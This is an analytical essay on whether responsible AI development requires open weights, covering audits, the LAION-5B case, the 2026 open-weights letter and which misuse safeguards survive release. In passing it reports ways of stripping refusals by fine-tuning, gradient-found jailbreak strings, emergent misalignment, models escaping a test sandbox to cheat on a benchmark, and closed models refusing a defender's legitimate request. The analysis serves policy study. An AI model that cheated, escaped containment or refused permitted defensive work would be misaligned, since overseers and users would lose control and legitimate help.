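Evidence is much more useful for settling whether openness is a means to other goods. The case for openness would be stronger if outsiders with the weights or data regularly found and fixed faults that they would have missed with only documents or a hosted service. It would be weaker if controlled access gave the same results with less misuse, or if developers published models that nobody had the money or skill to examine. Jobin and colleagues cite a similar view of transparency as "a proethical condition for enabling or impairing other ethical practices or principles". The same disclosure can serve one purpose and damage another. If openness is a means to other goods, a developer should publish the parts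 that do some good and has no duty to publish the rest.

Making openness the default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something. This is reasonable if most releases do more good than harm and developers can recognise the exceptions before they publish. It also guards against companies presenting commercial secrecy as a safety measure, provided that someone outside the company assesses their reasons. The main difficulty is that a developer can't take back model weights once it has published them, whereas it can still release withheld weights later. For a model that might be very dangerous, this favours the opposite default, in which the developer has to show that release is safe enough. A default of openness could still make sense for small models, test reports and most datasets.

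One convincing example of a closed developer that is answerable and prevents foreseeable harm would be enough to show that openness is optional. Writer's transparency score of 72 in 2025 suggests that a closed company can be largely answerable, although the score doesn't measure conduct. The claim would be weaker if outsiders needed some check that no closed developer could offer. Independent testing of a model that the developer can't secretly change might be such a check, but a closed developer might be able to arrange this through an outside laboratory. A good closed developer wouldn't disprove the view that openness should be the default, because it might have had good reasons for withholding its weights.

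The claims can overlap because the reason people value openness, as an end or a means, is separate from how far it binds developers, as a default or an option. Many supporters of open models probably think openness should be the default because it is such a useful means. The OECD's position is weaker. It makes transparency a duty that varies with context and treats open tools as worth funding, which makes openness a useful option. None of the main texts supports an unconditional duty to publish, though some practitioners do.

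### How practitioners divide

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on responsible openness. The paper was written for FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The workshop's organisers invited people with experience of open AI or of AI's social effects, and asked them to nominate others. Of the 75 people who registered, 41 worked in academia, 15 in civil society, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation.

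After a day of talks, the participants worked in groups of seven to nine. They first described the world they would like to be living in ten years later, then listed actions that might lead to it, and finally proposed research. The organisers did not seek consensus, because they thought it would suppress minority views. The organisers wanted to see where plans based on similar hopes would become incompatible.

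The groups largely agreed about the future they wanted, including shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and respect for people's rights. They diverged when they had to decide what to do. Smith and colleagues found four tensions by comparing the notes and sticky labels that the groups had produced:

- **An end or a means.** Some contributions treated openness as something to maximise, while others valued it for what it could do for equity or communities.
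- **More releases or meaningful access.** Some focused on publishing more models and data. Others argued that people also need training, support and models suited to their needs.
- **Compulsory or conditional.** Some wanted to require openness, and others wanted limits to protect privacy, culture or safety.
- **Sufficient or dependent on governance.** Some expected openness itself to bring about shared control, and others thought that its value depended on who builds, governs and uses the systems.

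The third tension appeared within a single group. One of its proposals called openness "compulsory", while another allowed closure where marginalised groups needed protection. These contradict each other if taken literally, but they are compatible if openness is a strong default. Another proposal from the workshop took roughly this approach. Governments would make openness the norm for systems they fund, with narrow exceptions where it could endanger vulnerable groups. That leaves the harder problem of who decides when an exception applies, since the people at risk might well disagree with the developer.

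The evidence for the first tension is less convincing. To illustrate the view that openness is an end, Smith and colleagues quote one group's notes: "open = inclusive... open = unbiased". But someone who supports openness because it makes AI inclusive is treating it as a means, and evidence could refute their claim. Smith and colleagues also link proposals to protect open developers from legal penalties to the view that openness is an end, and proposals to hold developers liable to the view that it is a means. But someone could also want legal protection because open models are useful. The disagreement may often be about how reliably openness produces the benefits that both sides want.

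The workshop can't show how common these views are. Most participants lived in the United States, and more than half were academics. The organisers set out to invite people with an interest in open source, among others, and Mozilla, which supports open-source AI, helped to fund the event. There was no reported vote, and the researchers inferred the tensions mainly from proposals that were hard to reconcile, since there was little open argument. The main coder had helped to run the workshop, and the co-authors who discussed the interpretation had taken part in it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the geographical skew and possible selection bias, and recommend large surveys to test how widely people share these positions.

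The sample probably also affected which disagreements came up, and a meeting of security officials would probably have disagreed about other things. In none of the four tensions did anyone defend openness as merely optional, which is the position closest to the OECD's. The reasons for closure were mostly about consent, cultural knowledge and the safety of marginalised groups. Participants called for safeguards against misuse, but whether to withhold a model because criminals could use it in cyberattacks was not one of the main disagreements.

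Smith and colleagues also argue that the disagreement benefits companies. Because legitimate values support many degrees of openness, a company can choose the degree that suits its business and call it responsible. Outsiders can challenge such a company more easily if they first ask what reason it gives for its choice. If it says it publishes its weights so that outsiders can find faults, they can ask what else they need for that work and whether anyone has found any. If it says it withholds its weights for safety, they can ask what danger it found and who outside the company has examined the evidence.

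## The case that responsibility requires openness

The main official texts on responsible AI make transparency a duty but leave openness to the developer's judgement. People who think a responsible developer must also be open usually rely on one of two arguments. The first is that open models should end up with fewer dangerous flaws because more people can look for them. The second is that a few companies shouldn't control a technology this important, however well they behave.

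The scrutiny argument needs four premises:

1. Outsiders find flaws that the developer's own staff miss.
2. Finding them often takes more than sending a model questions and reading the answers.
3. Published weights give outsiders the access they need.
4. Once someone has found a flaw, someone fixes it.

If all four premises hold, a developer that keeps its weights private leaves in place flaws that other people would have found and removed. The evidence is fairly good for the first two, mixed for the third, and poor for the fourth when criminals want to exploit the flaw.

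### An outsider's discovery

The best-known example of outsiders finding a serious flaw involves LAION-5B, an open dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. It listed about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a text description, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION had tried to filter out child sexual abuse images before publishing the list, but its staff knew some might remain. "There's no guarantee all of them are out," its lead engineer wrote in an online chat, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*.

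According to Fortune (2023), someone in the field told David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, in September 2023 that a researcher had noticed worrying keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset. To search LAION-5B without viewing any abuse images, Thiel's team compared digital fingerprints of its images, called hashes, with databases of known abuse images that child-protection organisations maintain. Those databases contain only images that someone has already reported, so the team also looked for images that closely resembled the known ones, and outside organisations checked these possible matches (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

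The Stanford team examined more than 32 million entries. 404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that Stanford considered its count a significant undercount.

LAION disagreed about the scale. It withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after comparing the whole list with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection groups and more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008, and said that most of the others were probably dead by then (LAION, 2024). LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said this refuted claims of many thousands, but the limit applies only to images that those organisations already knew about.

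The case supports the first premise because an outsider found the images that LAION's own filters had missed. Nobody outside a company could have run the same search on a private dataset. The discovery also raised questions about a closed model, since Google had confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its image generator Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

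A sceptic can point out that the dataset had been public for more than a year before the discovery. Any user could have inspected it, but the discovery required a tip, a specialist, and access to databases that most researchers don't have. LAION could also have used those databases before publishing, as it now advises others to do. So openness made the discovery possible but not likely, and a careful insider with the right partners might have made it earlier.

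Openness also made the problem worse, because everyone who downloaded the list received links to abuse images. Thiel thought a dataset like this should have been confined to research, if anyone built it at all, and that nobody should have published it without much more careful checking.

### What questions can't reveal

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compared this with "white-box" access, which lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it.

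An auditor cannot ask a model every possible question. If the model misbehaves on one input in ten million, an auditor who tries 100,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, but a service that answers a billion questions a day would produce it about a hundred times in that day.

An auditor with a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently than one who sees only its outputs. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of an input would affect the chance of a bad output. The auditor changes the input in the direction that makes failure more likely, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million values. A single pass backwards through the model gives the gradient for all of them, while the simplest way to estimate it from outputs alone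 takes about three million queries.

This is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Researchers have found ways around that, and their programs produce apparent gibberish that makes a chatbot stop refusing requests. Human testers would be very unlikely to think of these strings. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts that people wrote, which requires only the ability to question the model. The advantage of having the weights was therefore clearer for image systems than for chatbots.

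The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor who can only question the model has to collect examples and hope they are representative. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also train a simple program to tell from that activity which kind of user is speaking. If the program can't, the model probably isn't using the information, and this is stronger evidence than any number of reassuring answers. These methods are still imperfect, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works.

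Auditors who have the weights can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability comes back, the developer had only hidden it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, because it lets auditors test how the actual system behaves and carries less risk than fuller access. This matters for commercial products, in which filters and system instructions surround the model. Someone who tests only the weights of a bank's chatbot could miss a fault in the bank's filter. This shows that auditors need to query the finished product as well, but it doesn't show that queries are enough.

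### Whether published weights give the access needed

Research on "emergent misalignment" shows that open weights are useful, but also that researchers can do a lot without them. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, on about 6,000 examples of code containing security holes. The model then began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found this serious and surprising fault using only the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, and they also reproduced it in open-weight models.

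Explaining the fault required more access. Later that year Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the same behaviour in an open-weight model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the harmful answers, and when they removed it, the harmful behaviour largely disappeared, even in copies they had fine-tuned on different data. OpenAI's service didn't let customers inspect or edit GPT-4o's internal activity, so outsiders couldn't have done this work on the original model. OpenAI's own researchers had that access and published a similar study.

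Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Researchers can also return to published weights years later, whereas a company may withdraw a hosted model at any time. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends considering open weights partly for this reason, though repeating an analysis exactly may also require the same software, settings and hardware.

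Work on open models can also expose flaws in closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 before trying them on the closed models. The closed models' developers learned about a weakness they would otherwise have missed, but so did everyone else who could run the open model.

Some questions about a model, such as what data Llama 4 was trained on, require more than its weights to answer. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The scrutiny argument therefore supports publishing data and records at least as strongly as it supports publishing weights.

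Auditors also don't always need the weights to be public. Casper and colleagues think developers could give auditors nearly the same access while keeping the weights on their own servers. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because it suggests that society could have models scrutinized without developers releasing the weights.

Supporters of open weights can reply that someone has to grant an auditor private access. Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict access unless the law requires otherwise, since they have strong incentives to do so. Thiel needed nobody's permission, and LAION complained that it first heard about his report from a journalist, one day before publication. Published weights, unlike private access, let people investigate a developer that would rather not be investigated. This freedom is valuable, but it comes from letting anyone use the model for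 any purpose, which also makes misuse hard to prevent.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, where public scrutiny has a good record. When someone finds a security hole in an open-source program, the maintainers rewrite the faulty lines and publish a new version, which users install. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue that the benefits of openness in software, including security, don't fully carry over to AI. The comparison is probably weakest when it comes to repairing flaws.

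A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so developers can't fix a bad answer by rewriting a faulty line of code. Instead, they usually train the model on examples of better answers. Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place, require many examples and create new faults. Access to the weights can help, because someone who knows which part of a model causes a fault can correct it more precisely. But this kind of correction is still experimental, whereas fixing bugs in ordinary software is routine.

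Even a good fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. LAION asked everyone who held the old dataset to delete it or remove the bad links, but couldn't make anyone comply. It offered a way to remove the links without revealing which ones led to abuse. According to IT World Canada, Stanford said that open datasets with no central host are hard to clean up or stop from spreading.

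The models trained on the data were even harder to deal with. Thiel wanted legitimate websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly where people used it to make abusive images, according to Fortune (2023). The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later. That made the model harder to find, but people who already had the file could still use and share it.

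Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use for years, so the difference is partly one of degree. But most companies want a patch for a security hole, whereas someone making abusive pictures, like the fraudster with the fake invoices, doesn't want a model that refuses. Scrutiny is therefore much less effective against flaws that make a model useful to criminals, and publishing such a flaw may help them more than anyone else.

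The developer of a closed model has an advantage in fixing faults, because it can replace the model even for customers who would rather keep the fault. But it might decide the repair isn't worth the money, and then its customers can only complain or leave. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can have the fault repaired without waiting for the developer.

Even if nobody can repair a released model, outside scrutiny of it can improve later ones. Other dataset builders learned from LAION's experience that automatic filters weren't reliable enough and that they should use hash lists from child-protection groups. This is probably the best defence of the fourth premise. But it supports publishing models that are safe enough to learn from, and gives little support to releasing one whose first serious flaw could be catastrophic.

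### The argument from power

Supporters of the power argument could accept every criticism of the scrutiny argument. They hold that control of AI by a few companies is harmful in itself, and that publishing weights spreads that control to other people.

A company that runs a widely used closed model decides what the model will refuse to do, who may use it, what it costs and when it changes. Customers who have built a business on the model may find it hard to leave. A Chatham House essay makes this case against closed development. The companies might be malicious, but they might also make mistakes. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) compares the danger to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which followed a series of cost-cutting decisions by BP, and suggests that fierce competition could push AI companies into similar mistakes. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability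 AI, said he published models because he didn't want "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

Others think advanced models require some concentration. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* sets out the economic case that companies have less reason to pay for the next model if rivals can copy an expensive one for nothing. But it also describes how a company that controls both a model and the products around it can entrench its position. Someone could accept the economic case and still regard concentrated power as a harm, just as people can support patents and still dislike the monopolies they create.

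A more difficult objection is that sharing control of a dangerous thing can do more harm than concentrating it, even if concentrated power is always harmful. Seger and colleagues discuss AI tools for finding new drugs, which people can easily adapt to find new poisons. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from such a tool. A trusted laboratory could use it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone, which would spread the benefit without spreading the means of making chemical weapons.

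Much of the disagreement comes from the word "democratising", which companies use for several aims. Seger and colleagues distinguish four, and publishing a model's weights affects each differently.

| What is democratised | Meaning | Likely effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI tools | Helps those who have suitable hardware or can rent it; a cheap hosted service may reach more people |
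| Development | More people can build and adapt AI | Helps directly, though people also need skills, data and computing power |
| Profits | More people share the money AI earns | Little, beyond making it harder for developers to charge high prices |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | None by itself, because the developer alone decides whether to publish |

Seger and colleagues give priority to governance. They argue that if the people affected by a technology would choose to restrict it, then restricting it is the democratic decision, as it is with certain medicines. On this view, Stability AI acted much like the unelected entity that Mostaque warned about, because it made an irreversible decision that affected everyone and gave the public no say in it.

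A company that keeps the weights private also makes that decision without asking the public, but a government can later order it to share a closed model and can't recall an open one. A defender of the power argument might answer that a company with enough money and influence could become too strong for any government to give it orders. How likely that is depends on politics and probably varies from country to country.

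### Whether open weights spread control

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute the other premise. In *Nature* in 2024 they argued that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, because developers need more than a model. They also need data, labour, software tools and computing power, and a few large companies control most of the computing power. A start-up that downloads a free model may still rent its computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Large companies can also gain from openness, because outsiders improve their models and tools without pay and get used to working with them. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) discussed an earlier version of the paper, which said that "AI systems don't operate like traditional software" and that people were wrong to expect open AI to bring the benefits promised for open-source software.

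This argument is convincing about who can build the most advanced models. Publishing the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train doesn't give anyone else the money to train one like it. The argument is less convincing about who can use and adapt models that already exist. A business with its own copy of a model can change cloud providers, keep its data private, and carry on working if the developer raises prices or closes the business's account. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, that can run on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers.

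Meta's behaviour shows how limited this independence is. The company published the weights of its Llama models for years, and many people's plans depended on its continuing to do so. In April 2026 it launched a new family of models, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and it has since started keeping its flagship models closed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Meta wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the model in September. In October it published Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that company representative Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

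Meta has only partly abandoned openness. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin. Without it and a model from the start-up Reflection, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. For users outside China, the supply of good open models depends on decisions by a few companies, most of them Chinese.

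Nobody can take Llama or Muse Spark Open away from people who have downloaded them, but old models lose their value as better ones appear. Open weights give users lasting control over a particular model but almost no control over what its developer does next. This does reduce developers' power, but much less than Mostaque's slogan about AI "by the people, for the people" suggests.

### The open letter of July 2026

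Both arguments became part of a public dispute in July 2026. Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best American systems. American officials began to talk about cracking down on Chinese AI. On 24 July, a week after the announcement, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter didn't mention China or Moonshot.

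Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 77 signatories in an early count by PPC Land. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

The signatories' economic case is a version of the argument about power. They say open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own models or paying the highest prices for every task. They expect more competition in models, chips, cloud services and applications. They also want customers to keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

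They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They say a wide community can test open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.

The letter's signatories admit that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't explain how finding weaknesses in a model would help once people who want to exploit them have copies. They argue that a ban would be the wrong response to this risk, which may be true but doesn't reduce the risk.

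The signatories ask the government to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of testing;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- leave distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, largely alone, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts.

The letter's signatories make no commitments of their own. A company could sign without ever publishing a model, which helps explain why Google and OpenAI could support the letter while selling mostly closed models. The signatories argue that governments should allow and encourage openness, but they don't claim that a responsible developer has to practise it.

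An incident that month gave some support to their point about defence. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the records of the attack for Hugging Face, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A defender can't wait during an attack for a supplier to approve an exception. But the incident doesn't show that defenders generally gain more from open models than attackers do, and suppliers could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance.

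### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website titled *Our position on open-weights models*. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

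Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open-weight models may add to these risks, because developers can't easily monitor them, keep safeguards on them or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

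He proposes three other policies. The United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop them from being smuggled there. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would like these tests to be global, and he thinks China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

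Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, increase competition. He also accepts their remedy for distillation, though he means something much tougher by it. He rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

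The signatories were more cautious than this suggests, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Still, Amodei's biological example is a good reply to anyone who generalises from software, because a company can sometimes patch software within hours, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

The pre-release tests he proposes can show whether a model is able to help design a weapon, but they can't settle whether defenders will gain more than attackers, because that depends on how hospitals, governments and criminals respond. He also doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody may publish its weights, mandatory testing could prevent the release of the most capable open models without banning open models as a category. Some signatories would probably consider that one of the premature restrictions they oppose.

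Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concedes that nobody can recall a downloaded model but still recommends building more open models. He argues that if American developers stop releasing them, the rest of the world will use Chinese open models, which may be less safe. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. His plan makes sense only if researchers can develop safeguards that users can't easily remove.

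### Who stands to gain

Nvidia sells more chips when more people run AI models, whoever made them, and it would lose sales under Amodei's proposed chip controls. Many other signatories rent out computers, host open models or build products on them, so free models reduce their costs or bring them customers.

Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models, and cheap open models put pressure on its prices. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public at the time of the dispute, after being valued at $965 billion. A crackdown on distillation would hamper competitors that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Critics reply that distillation is a standard technique, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to defend intellectual property after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump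 administration, had already suggested that greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

OpenAI had reasons to support both sides, since it sells closed models but has also published an open one. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, yet within days OpenAI had signed the letter. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the signatories' defence of distillation was surprising, especially for OpenAI, which had itself warned about distillation.

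Either side could be right despite these interests, but what each side conceded against its own interest deserves extra weight. Companies that profit from open models admitted that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The head of a company that competes with open models wrote that most of the economic case for them is correct, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop attackers.

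## Which restrictions on misuse survive the release of weights

Both sides in the July 2026 dispute accepted that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. But publication doesn't affect all restrictions on misuse equally. Some restrictions are in the weights and are copied with them. Others are programs or checks on the developer's servers, and a few are only promises that users make.

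Developers of closed models use several restrictions at once, so that a request that gets past one may still be stopped by another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes using training, blocking and monitoring together. The table shows what happens to eight common restrictions when a developer publishes the weights.

| Restriction | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
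|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | The model never learns it | Mostly survives, though users can supply the material themselves |
| Training the model to refuse | The model declines many harmful requests | Survives only in copies that nobody has altered |
| Filtering requests and answers | Separate software blocks harmful text | Works only if whoever runs the model installs it |
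| Identity checks | The developer decides who gets access | None on copies; a company that runs the model for others can check its own customers |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can spot abuse and close accounts | None on private machines; hosting companies can watch their own services |
| Later fixes | The developer changes the model for everyone | Each user decides whether to install them |
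| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Websites can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work |
| Terms of use | The developer can cut off anyone who breaks them | A court may enforce them, if someone discovers who broke them |

### Restrictions inside the weights

A developer might remove papers on making viruses more dangerous from its training data. A model that never learned this material can't repeat it, whoever runs the model. For a closed model, this filtering is one protection among several, but for an open model it may be the strongest one left. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology through up to 10,000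 rounds of further training.

This protection has gaps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a user can supply the missing material along with a question. They add that researchers haven't yet established which texts give a model which abilities. Skills are probably harder to filter out than facts. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks, but its model kept most of its hacking skill, perhaps because much of what helps a model break into programs also helps it write them.

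Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves most of its knowledge in place. The model may still contain the answers, and anyone who has downloaded it can fine-tune it to give them.

### How long refusals last

Research from 2025 and 2026 consistently finds that people can remove refusals from open models with few resources. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that a few harmful examples can be enough to do this. It also warns that developers often test safety only on the original model, which makes the safeguards look more resilient than they are.

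NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had stripped of refusals using one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing the refusals can take a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that this used to require a senior data scientist, but anyone can now do it on a laptop costing about $400.

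Many of those 6,000 uploaded models are probably variants of the same few originals, so the number is weak evidence of how many people use them or why. Some uses are legitimate: police may want to simulate a terrorist's planning, and security researchers need models that will discuss attacks. A cheap laptop also couldn't alter a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues think the expense of altering the largest models limits such tampering mainly to well-resourced groups. But only one group has to do the work, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

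Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive further training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines fifteen such defences and concludes that their protection erodes as training continues. The attacker decides how long to continue, so a defence that holds for 100 rounds of training offers little reassurance if the attacker can run 1,000. For two of the defences, repeating the original test with different random starting points or small changes in method also overturned the first conclusions.

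*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) expresses optimism about further research but predicts that safeguards will resist only "some degree of intervention". It also notes that companies have limited incentives to develop better ones. The developer pays for a durable safeguard, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the company who might otherwise have been harmed.

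Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for harmful tasks and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high capability. If that result is right, an attacker could make those models willing to help with such tasks but not very good at them. Weak refusals therefore matter more as open models improve, a concern shared by a researcher quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

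Refusals still have some value in an open model, because many users never alter it. They may stop a person who asks for something dangerous on impulse, or a customer who asks a shop's chatbot a harmful question. They offer much less protection against someone willing to spend an afternoon looking for a version that doesn't refuse.

### Restrictions outside the weights

Filters are separate programs that read a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. A person who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Some developers publish filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which a school would probably install but a fraudster wouldn't. The same problem affects hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A company can add them to everything its service produces, but Tse and colleagues note that users of open models can remove them or never add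 them.

Identity checks let a developer offer a dangerous ability to some people and withhold it from others. Anthropic relies on them for Mythos 5.2. The checks are much less useful when a developer hands out the weights themselves. Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and somebody leaked it online within a week (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

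Monitoring can reveal misuse that a filter would miss. One request for a polite email to an editor looks harmless, but hundreds of them under seven different names look suspicious. How much anyone can monitor an open model depends on where it runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between private machines, general cloud services and companies that specialise in hosting models. The developer sees nothing by default in any of these cases. A specialist host at least knows which models its customers are using, so it could work with the developer to look for abuse.

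The developer of a closed model can fix or withdraw it for everyone, but neither step affects the copies of an open model that people already have, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. Bengio and colleagues still consider removal from sites such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person may find a copy elsewhere.

Terms of use still apply after a model's weights are downloaded, but they are harder to enforce. The developer of a closed model can shut down an account without going to court, whereas the developer of an open model has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and bring a case, possibly in another country. Licences are therefore likely to influence an identifiable company with assets much more than a criminal gang.

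### What monitoring caught in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* called the campaigns "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used the chatbot to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Several of the resulting stories circulated so widely that fact-checkers investigated them and officials issued denials.

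The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

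Unlike readers of the articles, OpenAI could see that the Iranian accounts mostly gave their instructions in Persian and that both groups used ChatGPT to write internal reports. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the Russian operators' updates to their bosses provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had used an open model on their own computers, its developer would have had none of this evidence.

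OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a wider operation that the company had also found through monitoring that summer. Investigating AI-generated posts on social media led it to a website with misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

But the October case also shows that a ban may achieve little. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so much of the campaign's work was already public when OpenAI announced the bans. Much of the Social Research Center's published material seemed to come from its human employees. OpenAI said that the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The bans took away a useful tool, but the operators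 could probably carry on without it.

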